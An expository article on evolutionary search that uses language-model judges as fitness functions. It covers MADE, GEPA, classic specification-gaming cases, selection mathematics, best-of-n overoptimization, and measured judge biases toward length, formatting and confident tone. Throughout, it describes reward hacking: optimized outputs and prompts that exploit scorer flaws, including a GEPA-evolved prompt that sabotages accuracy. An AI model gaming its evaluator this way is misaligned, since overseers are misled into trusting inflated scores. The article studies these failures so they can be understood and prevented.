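# Evolutionary search against language model judges and the exploitation of fitness functions

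## How evolutionary search uses a language model as its judge

Evolutionary search is a family of optimization methods modelled on breeding. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, discards the low scorers, makes altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats. The fitness function is the rule that assigns the scores. For decades engineers wrote it as ordinary code that measured, for example, the length of a route, the number of tests a program passes, or the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls. More recently, researchers have used large language models, first to write the altered copies and then also to score work for which no formula for quality exists, such as essays, charts or research proposals.

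A language model that scores candidates in an evolutionary search is called a judge. The search copies candidates that the judge scores highly, whether or not they deserve it. Scores can therefore rise because the population is getting better at the task, or because it is drifting towards features the judge overrates, such as length, a confident tone, flattery or certain vocabulary.

### The loop

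Evolution needs only three conditions: replication, variation, and differences in fitness. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) take this list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A computer can supply all three. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple evolutionary search that uses a language model, and ran it with 15 different models on 8 tasks to compare them.

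The search starts with an initial population of valid solutions. The fitness function scores each one, and output that the program cannot parse gets zero. The program then draws parents from the top 20%, with probability proportional to their scores, and puts them into a prompt. A language model acts as the mutation operator, writing ten new candidates based on the parents. These offspring join the pool, and the program removes duplicates and drops the lowest scorers if the pool exceeds its fixed size. The next generation then begins. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 generations.

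Many designs also copy the best candidates unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism, so that they aren't lost to mutation. Selection pressure is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of surviving and being copied. Breeding only from the top 20% creates more selection pressure than breeding from the top half.

Older evolutionary algorithms mostly altered candidates at random. A language model instead reads the parent candidates, often with their scores, and writes a revision aimed at a higher score. Zhang and colleagues found that successful runs made frequent small improvements near candidates that already scored highly, while the novelty of the candidates did not predict the final result. The search therefore mostly refines what already scores well, which is fine if the score is accurate.

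Almost anything that can be written as text can evolve this way. The candidates in that study were tours through 30 or 60 cities, instructions for a second model that summarizes dialogues or simplifies text, equations fitted to data, and small programs that pack items into bins. Some of these, such as the tours, are answers, while others, such as the instructions, produce answers. The quality of an evolved tour affects only that one answer, but an evolved prompt's effects, including any the judge wrongly rewarded, recur every time the prompt is used.

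### Scoring by code and scoring by judge

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems of this kind, get their scores from code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, gives the example of finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or cycles of length four. The language model writes programs that generate graphs. The evaluator, "a deterministic piece of code", runs each program, counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for any forbidden cycle.

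When code scores the candidates, nobody has to rely on a model's judgement of the result. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Anyone can check the procedure and count the multiplications. They also note that the user must supply an automatic metric, which rules out many tasks. Code still determines whether a program works, but AlphaEvolve can optionally use separate language model calls to grade traits that are hard to compute, such as the program's simplicity. The system can add these grades to the other scores or use them to discard candidates.

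An essay cannot be scored by running it, as a program can. The older solution, called interactive evolutionary computation, was to have people score every candidate, which is slow. A language model judge can score thousands of candidates overnight.

Judges give their verdicts in several forms. The simplest is a number, say from 1 to 5. Another is a pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two candidates and picks the better. A search that needs one score per candidate then has to turn wins and losses into ratings, usually with the Elo system from chess, in which the expected chance that A beats B is

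1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of matches. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, evolved debate strategies under Elo ratings that rewarded winning the debate in some experiments and getting the answer right in others.

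Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses, holds tournaments in which a language model compares hypotheses, and feedback from these matches shapes the next revisions. Each hypothesis receives an Elo rating, which describes its standing among the other entrants as judged by the model. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that the ratings, averaged across 203 research goals, rose steadily over the course of a run, but they note that the metric is "not based on independent ground truth". Their check with human experts covered 11 goals. The experts ranked four systems from 1 (best) to 4, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the overall average of 2.5. Laboratory work gives firmer support. Three of five drugs tested as treatments for a leukaemia reduced the viability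 of leukaemia cells, although experts had picked those five from the system's top thirty suggestions, so the result partly reflects their selection.

The remaining common form is the checklist.

### MADE: evolution on a judge's word

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, set out to run the entire loop without a computed metric. They worry that a judge's overall impression is too noisy and biased to steer a search, and that candidates might evolve to fit those biases. Their system, MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), therefore splits the judgment into smaller questions. One language model, the decomposer, turns the user's request into a list of requirements that can each be checked with a yes or no. For example, it replaces "Is this chart good?" with questions such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?"

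A second model, the creator, writes four candidates. Where a candidate is code, the system runs it and passes the product, such as the finished chart, to the judge; code that fails to run drops out. The judge marks each of the k requirements with a 1 or a 0 and writes comments on what is missing. Fitness is the share met:

fitness = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k.

A candidate that meets six requirements out of eight scores 0.75. The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, the top half become parents, and the creator revises the parents using the judge's comments. The run stops after three rounds, or earlier if a candidate meets every requirement. With a population of four and at least one candidate carried over each round, a run produces at most thirteen distinct candidates. This is a very small search compared with AlphaEvolve, which typically draws thousands of samples. The creator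 was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the judge was the stronger GPT-4o.

MADE met 61.9% of the requirements on DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI programming projects with 365 requirements in total, while the strongest rival met 39.9%. A requirement counted only if the ones it depends on were also met. On the hard part of InfoBench, which tests following instructions with many constraints, the share of outputs that satisfied every constraint rose from 72% to 95%. The texts did not get longer (about 2,025 characters before and 1,987 after), so padding, a known way to impress judges, does not explain that gain.

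The 39.9%, though, is the score of GPT-Pilot, a separate coding agent. The best of MADE's initial candidates already met 48.5% of the requirements, so evolution itself added 13.4 points. Over the same three rounds, the number of projects solved completely fell from two (3.64%) to one (1.82%), while GPT-Pilot solved three. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the fitness function, which gives equal credit for every requirement and no extra credit for a finished program.

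GPT-Pilot's 39.9% comes from *Agent-as-a-Judge*, in which the creators of DevAI, Zhuge and colleagues (2024), graded the same outputs in several ways. An AI agent that could open and inspect the project files gave 39.89%, three human experts settled on 28.96% after long debate, and a plain language model judge gave 4.09%. A DevAI percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what scored it, and Zhao and colleagues do not say, for either DevAI or InfoBench. It is also unclear which requirements guided the search, because their paper describes the list both as pre-defined and as the decomposer's output. If MADE used the benchmark's own list, it selected candidates on the same requirements used to score the final results.

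For the other two benchmarks, the paper states that the judge agent that guided the search also gave the reported scores, which makes them weak evidence of improvement. Average scores rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on BigGen, a test of reasoning, planning and similar abilities, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on MatPlotBench, a test of chart drawing. Any working search raises the score it selects on, so these scores could have risen even if the answers and charts did not get better. No human rater or second judge checked whether they did.

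Zhao and colleagues tested whether their judge was stable by adding noise to the chart images and, in another trial, raising the randomness of the judge's output. Single scores still agreed closely across repetitions (intraclass correlations of 0.933 and 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the judge is repeatable but not that it is unbiased, since a judge that always overrated one colour scheme would pass the same test.

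The comparison also used unequal budgets. On InfoBench and MatPlotBench, MADE cost roughly five and seventeen times as much as the single model draft it was compared with. The natural control is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score, with n chosen so that both methods cost the same. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), which reanalyses logged runs on mathematics and system optimization, finds that drawing separate samples often does as well as evolution while using far fewer tokens. MADE's tasks are different, so the finding is only a reason for doubt.

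One of MADE's experiments suggests that revision helps. When the creator received only scores, without the judge's comments, the MatPlotBench result was 54.3, about 5.5 points lower than with the comments. But the same judge writes the comments and gives the final mark, so a creator that reads its criticisms should score higher with that judge whether or not the work improves.

### GEPA: evolving the prompt

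While MADE evolves an answer to one request, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) evolves the instructions a model follows for a whole class of requests. It has become a standard tool for experiments on how prompts change when optimized against a flawed score. GEPA uses two models, which Biddulph and Carroll (2026) call the executor and the optimizer in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. The executor does the tasks under a candidate prompt, and the optimizer rewrites the prompt without changing either model's weights.

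Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, first split the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. The pool of candidates begins with one simple prompt, which gets a score on every task in the selection set. Then the loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a candidate prompt from the pool.
2. Run the executor with it on a small batch from the feedback set, and record the outputs, the scores and any text the scoring produced, such as compiler errors or failed items of a rubric.
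3. Show this record to the optimizer, which works out what went right or wrong and writes a revised prompt. This is the reflection step.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same small batch. If the average score has not improved, discard it.
5. If it has improved, score the revised prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

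Reflection can expand a one-line prompt into a page of instructions. The starting prompt for a module that writes the second query in a two-step search only named the input and output fields. The evolved prompt contained instructions to find documents the first search had missed and to avoid paraphrasing the original question, along with an example about the population of Madeira. A score alone could not have conveyed this information in so few trials.

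The acceptance test in step 4 takes little compute, but a prompt can easily pass it by luck. The selection set corrects for luck, because a prompt that passed only thanks to an easy batch will do worse there. It doesn't correct for faults in the scoring, since both sets use the same scorer.

GEPA is most distinctive in how it chooses parent prompts. A search that always breeds from the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck, spending its budget on failed attempts to refine one early success. GEPA instead looks at each selection task separately. It keeps the prompts that have the top score on at least one task, then removes any that another prompt equals or beats on every task. It picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the top score. An invented example with three prompts and three tasks shows the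 effect.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 2 in 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 in 3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 | none |

Prompt C has the best average score and would be returned if the run ended now, but it leads on no task and so produces no offspring. Prompt A produces the most offspring despite having the worst average. This method keeps prompts that excel at particular tasks, because their strategies might later combine well with others. However, it also means that a prompt can become a parent because the judge was badly wrong on a single task.

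Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with the small open model Qwen3 8B on four tasks. They measured a gain of 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 when the search always bred from the best prompt and 5.1 when it kept the best four. They also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights. Over six tasks, GEPA gained 9.6 points using between about 1,800 and 7,100 trial runs per task, while the reinforcement learning method gained 3.7 points using 24,000. The reinforcement learning method did better on one of the six tasks, a set of competition mathematics problems.

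The algorithm works the same way whether the score is an exact match with a known answer, the share of tests passed, or a judge's opinion. Agrawal and colleagues inverted the score so that GEPA searched for harmless-seeming prompts that made a model fail. One such prompt, padded with trivia about honey and the Nile, cut the model's accuracy on competition problems from 76% to 10%. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on scores with deliberate loopholes, and the evolved prompts described the loopholes in plain English.

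### High fitness, wrong behaviour

Evolutionary search exploited flaws in fitness functions long before language models. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land, using their average speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. He hoped they would develop legs or a snake-like motion. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high average speed over such a short period. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

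Fixing one flaw in a fitness function can introduce another. Lehman and colleagues, who collected these stories from the researchers involved, describe Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve creatures that jump. He first rewarded the greatest height of the centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into towers instead of jumping. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold, still without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

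Evolved programs also exploit their fitness functions. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, was given a sorting program to fix, and its fitness function checked whether the output was in order. It evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted those files, which gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. According to Lehman and colleagues, such cases occur because a loophole is often easier to reach than the behaviour the researcher intended.

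Even with better mutation operators, candidates can still score well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) describes a current benchmark for scheduling database transactions whose evaluator never checks that a schedule covers the whole workload, so a partial schedule passes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions AlphaEvolve candidates that got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of data.

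The score that a search optimizes is its proxy score. For GenProg, this was the number of tests passed. True quality is what the people running the search want, which in that case was a program that sorts. They have to estimate it from evidence independent of the proxy score, for example by reading what the program prints. An exploit is a feature of an output that raises the proxy score without raising true quality, such as the empty list in the GenProg case. Biddulph and Carroll use a narrower term, reward hacking, for behaviour that raises the proxy score and lowers true quality. An exploit can also leave true quality unchanged, as when a paragraph of confident filler raises the score by a point without affecting the substance.

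Sims and Krcah could find exploits by watching their creatures, and could prevent those exploits by rewriting a few lines of the fitness function. When the fitness function is a language model judge, the rule that awards the filler a point is somewhere in the model's weights, so researchers can't remove it by editing a few lines of code.

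## Why selection favours the judge's mistakes

When a judge gives an essay an extra point for confident filler, the mistake normally affects only that essay's score, but in an evolutionary search it also makes the essay more likely to be copied. Plant and animal breeders have long had a formula for how fast each trait that contributes to a total score spreads when they select on that score.

### One round of selection

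Write a candidate's score as

S = Q + bB + e.

Q is true quality in points on the judge's scale. B is the amount of some feature that the judge overvalues, such as confident phrasing, and b is the number of undeserved points each unit of B adds. The last term, e, is random noise, which would change if the judge scored the same text again.

Suppose the search keeps the top half of the population as parents. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the parents' average score exceeds the population's by i × σ(S). Here σ(S) is the standard deviation of the scores, and i is the selection intensity, which depends only on the share kept. It is 0.80 for the top half and 1.40 for the top fifth. For each point by which a candidate's score exceeds the average, its Q exceeds the average by Cov(Q, S) / σ(S)², the slope of the regression line. Multiplying the two gives

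rise in Q = i × Cov(Q, S) / σ(S),

and the same formula works for B. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2019), in *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index*, apply it to maize, where breeders select on an index that combines several traits. They warn that without constraints on the index, individual traits can move up or down uncontrolled. B is a trait of this kind.

If Q, B and e vary independently, Cov(Q, S) is the variance of Q, and Cov(B, S) is b times the variance of B. The table shows the results for b = 0.5 when B and e both have a standard deviation of 1. In the early column, Q also has a standard deviation of 1. In the late column, it has fallen to 0.2 because the search has used up the easy improvements and the remaining candidates are about equally good.

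| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Q | 1 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of S | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Rise in Q among the parents | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Rise in B among the parents | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Share of the lasting score gain that comes from the bias | 20% | 86% |

The judge is equally biased in both columns, but the candidates no longer differ much in quality, so differences in B decide more of the contests. Breeders also see useful variation run out. In one of Cerón-Rojas and Crossa's maize simulations, the estimated response to selection fell from 16.3 in the first cycle to 11.5 in the seventh. Variation in B may take much longer to run out, since a text can nearly always be a little longer or more confident.

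In this model, weaker selection slows the exploit and the improvement by the same proportion. Stronger selection, keeping the top fifth instead of the top half, raises the early figures to 0.93 for Q and 0.47 for B but leaves their ratio unchanged.

The model assumes independence, normal distributions and full inheritance (offspring get all of their parents' Q and B). Real searches depart from all three assumptions, so the numbers show the direction of change but are not exact forecasts. For example, a judge that scores from 1 to 5 cannot produce a normal distribution. If the mutation operator copies a confident tone more faithfully than a sound argument, B spreads faster relative to Q than the table shows.

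Independence matters most, because without it true quality can fall. Suppose padding displaces substance, so candidates with more B tend to have less Q. Selection then lowers Q whenever the covariance between Q and B is below −σ(Q)²/b. In the early column that threshold is −2, which the covariance cannot reach when both standard deviations are 1. In the late column it is −0.08, which corresponds to a correlation of only −0.4, so a trade-off that only slows gains in Q at the start can lower Q later.

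### Lucky scores and consistent bias

Selection also favours luck. In the early column, the parents' noise term averages 0.53 above zero, as much as their gain in quality. Offspring don't inherit this luck, so their noise averages zero again and the mean score drops from 1.20 above the old average to 0.67. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) likewise splits a trait into a part that parents transmit and a part that they don't, and only the first contributes to the response to selection. The judge's bias belongs to the transmitted part, because the offspring of a confident essay are usually confident too. A gain that survives into the next generation is therefore not luck, but it may still come from exploiting the judge's bias.

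Elitism can also preserve lucky scores, if the program copies a candidate along with its recorded score. Among a hundred equally good candidates, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 noise standard deviations too high. The candidate that received it keeps its place until another one beats that score. Economists call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for best-of-n, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to systems that revise themselves.

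Scoring again helps identify a lucky candidate, since its second score will probably be lower. Averaging four scores cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. But averaging doesn't reduce the bias, which is the same every time, and it makes selection for the bias more efficient. When four scores are averaged in the late column, Q rises by 0.04 instead of 0.03, and B rises by 0.54 instead of 0.35.

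Rescoring can backfire in another way. Theorists usually assume that an algorithm rescores a parent each time it compares that parent with an offspring, so that one lucky score can't do lasting damage. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studied a simple elitist algorithm with one parent and one offspring. The algorithm had to turn a string of n bits into all ones, and each string was scored by the number of ones before its first zero. Noise sometimes flipped bits just before scoring. Without rescoring, the algorithm needed time proportional to n², as it does without noise, even when noise affected a fixed fraction of the scores. With rescoring, it could tolerate only noise rates that shrink almost as fast as 1/n².

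Each time a good parent is rescored, it may get a misleadingly low score and lose its place, whereas a real improvement can eventually overtake an inflated score. The rescoring in this analysis replaces the old score with a single new one, which is riskier than averaging several scores or rescoring the finalists before choosing a winner.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n is one round of selection in which a single candidate survives. It involves no mutation, so its effect can be calculated exactly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary outputs. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each output, and average this over the outputs that selection returns. A divergence of zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n,

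divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. The limit is 1.20 for n = 8 and 4.55 for n = 256, and each doubling of n adds less than 0.7. Earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. The bound is close when the n draws are nearly always different, as with long texts.

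*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, small enough to work out by hand.

| Output | Chance in one draw | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy score is nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Best-of-n picks the highest scorer among n draws, so it returns output 3 or lower only if every draw is output 3 or lower, which has probability 0.96ⁿ. It returns output 2 or lower with probability 0.80ⁿ, so the probability that it returns output 3 is 0.96ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ, or 55% for n = 8. The same method gives the probabilities of the other outputs, which are then used to calculate the averages.

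| n | Chance of output 3 | Chance of output 4 or 5 | Average true quality | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 28% | 8% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 55% | 28% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 27% | 73% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 256 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Up to n = 8, selection mostly replaces poor outputs with good ones. Beyond that, most batches contain overrated outputs, and these are selected. Someone who checked the judge on ordinary outputs would see a large error in only 1 of 25 cases, but with 256 draws those errors decide almost every result.

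True quality can also fall from the start. Wahi's other proxy gives its highest score, 0.90, to output 1, which is common but worthless. Under that proxy, true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2 and is almost zero at n = 8. The divergence bound depends only on n, so it is the same for both proxies.

Wahi uses the divergence d to derive a limit on how much selection can increase the judge's average overestimate. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, the increase is at most M√(d/2). For the proxy in the table, M is 1. At n = 8 the limit is 0.78 and the actual increase is 0.10. At n = 256 the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 1, which is already the largest increase possible when M is 1.

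Some errors do no harm. If the judge adds the same constant to every score, the ranking is unchanged, so best-of-n and breeding from the top half select the same candidates as they would with a perfect judge. In a search that draws parents with probability proportional to their scores, the constant weakens selection and slows the search, but better candidates are still favoured. For example, a candidate that scores 2 is twice as likely to be drawn as one that scores 1, but adding 10 to both scores reduces its advantage to 9%. A bias towards some feature is also harmless as long as every candidate has the feature to the same degree, though mutation can introduce differences.

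### Measuring the divergence of proxy score and true quality

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually given as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, not evolutionary search, and optimized against reward models, which are language models trained to output a score that predicts human preferences. A judge, by contrast, is usually a general model that scores by following instructions.

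Gao and colleagues needed thousands of measurements, and human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores, called gold scores, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized answers against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

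The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is now the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning the gold score also rose and fell, but along a different curve.

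Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimization pushing answers beyond the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Random noise alone cannot explain the fall. They prove that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. The linear model with an independent B behaves the same way. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that any evaluator compresses many qualities into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore get the same mark, and the fabricated argument is often easier to produce.

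These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and their "true quality" was the output of a model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n test with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks making the outputs worse. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

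Khalaf and colleagues asked which shapes the curve of true quality can take as n grows. They list four:

- a steady rise
- a rise followed by a fall, as Gao and colleagues measured
- a fall followed by a rise
- a fall from the start

When n is small, whether best-of-n selection raises or lowers true quality depends on whether quality and proxy score rise together across ordinary outputs. When n is very large, only the top of the ranking matters. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, yet from about n = 50, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response gave a true score about 10% higher than strict best-of-n. Choosing how soft to make the rule requires some measurements of true quality.

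The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it cannot, whatever the relation between the two scores. For example, four outputs, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, could have probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001 and true qualities 0, 1, 0 and 1. Average true quality is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The four shapes do cover every case in which true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If it changes direction more often, a curve that has fallen from its peak could recover, and one that has been rising could fall.

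### What further generations add

Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same unchanged model, so a rare exploit stays rare and takes many draws to find. In evolutionary search, the winners become parents, so an exploit that wins is more common in the next generation.

Wahi's five outputs show how quickly even mild selection compounds. Suppose each generation draws pairs from the one before, keeps the higher scorer of each pair and copies it exactly. Two generations select the highest scorer of four candidates. In a large population, g generations therefore have the same effect as best-of-n with n = 2^g, so the equivalent n doubles each generation. Three generations bring average true quality to its peak of 0.68, and eight bring it down to 0.18. Those eight generations take about 16 scorings per final output, compared with 256 for best-of-n.

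A small population gives some accidental protection, because a random group of 20 would contain output 5 only about one time in ten. Mutation weakens that protection. It can turn a slightly overconfident essay into a more confident one, and the next revision starts from there, so the search can reach texts that the original model would almost never have produced. The best-of-n bound no longer applies, because it measures distance from a fixed source of candidates. Gao and colleagues did not test evolutionary search, but they saw a similar difference in reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Without a penalty for drifting, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

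Over many generations, bias also matters more relative to noise, because the judge's random errors vary between generations and partly cancel, while a consistent bias pushes every generation in the same direction. In the linear model, with five generations under the early conditions and five under the late ones, Q rises by 2.67 in the first half and 0.14 in the second, while B rises by 1.33 and then 1.76. The average score rises by 0.67 points per generation in the first half and 0.20 in the second. To someone who sees only the scores, this looks like ordinary diminishing returns, although most of the later gain comes from the bias.

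## The errors judges make before anyone optimizes against them

The linear model assumed a judge that gives half a point for each unit of some irrelevant feature. To find out what real judges overvalue, researchers usually change one feature of an answer, such as its length, keep the content the same and see whether the verdict changes. These tests use a fixed set of outputs and involve no search.

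Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. Each judge saw a question with two answers and replied "A", "B" or "tie". The answers had the same content, but only one had the feature being tested, so an unbiased judge would reply "tie". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it picked the other. The score ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no net preference.

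### Length

To test the effect of length, Soumik used 50 answers averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178 words, which were meant to add detail but no new facts. The table gives the scores under a plain prompt and under a longer prompt with instructions to reason step by step and mark on a rubric. The last column gives results from a separate test of formatting.

| Judge | Longer answer, plain prompt | Longer answer, longer prompt | Formatted answer, plain prompt |
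|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

Under the plain prompt, three judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was near neutral and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.27, so Claude's true score may be zero. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" version was also shorter than the original. The longer prompt shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers. Anyone planning a search therefore has to measure the direction of this bias with the judge and prompt the search will use.

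The judges could tell when length was useful. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. Every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict these results. They tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for every judge, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both findings can be true, because ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so length may decide few comparisons but still decide those where everything else is equal. Late in a search, comparisons are closer to the second kind, because the remaining candidates are about equally good.

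Newer models still tend to give longer answers higher marks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. After adjusting for which model wrote the answer, the researchers found that doubling its length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. The physicians' review that could settle this is unfinished.

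Attempts to remove the bias towards long answers can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, the type of scoring model that Gao and colleagues used. Each model compared a wrong answer to a school maths problem with two correct ones, one of about 170 words and one padded to about 480. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer models, trained on data curated to prevent this, penalized padding so heavily that they scored some short wrong answers above long correct ones.

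### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. He compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Four judges strongly preferred Markdown. Two people, one of them Soumik, looked at 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference was generally strongest on mathematical and factual questions, where headings and lists may help. On creative writing it was weak or absent for most judges, and GPT-4o preferred prose.

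Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a harder test. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked, added a feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts turned wrong. To test the effect of position, they left the answers unchanged and put the worse one first.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Agreement with user | Position |
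|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 11.9% | 25.4% |

Part of this is instability rather than bias. Across the study's twelve features, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right, and a bias towards the worse answer cannot explain those 291. However, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked it as people had. This filter removed the pairs that fooled Gemini, so the percentages may understate errors that judges share.

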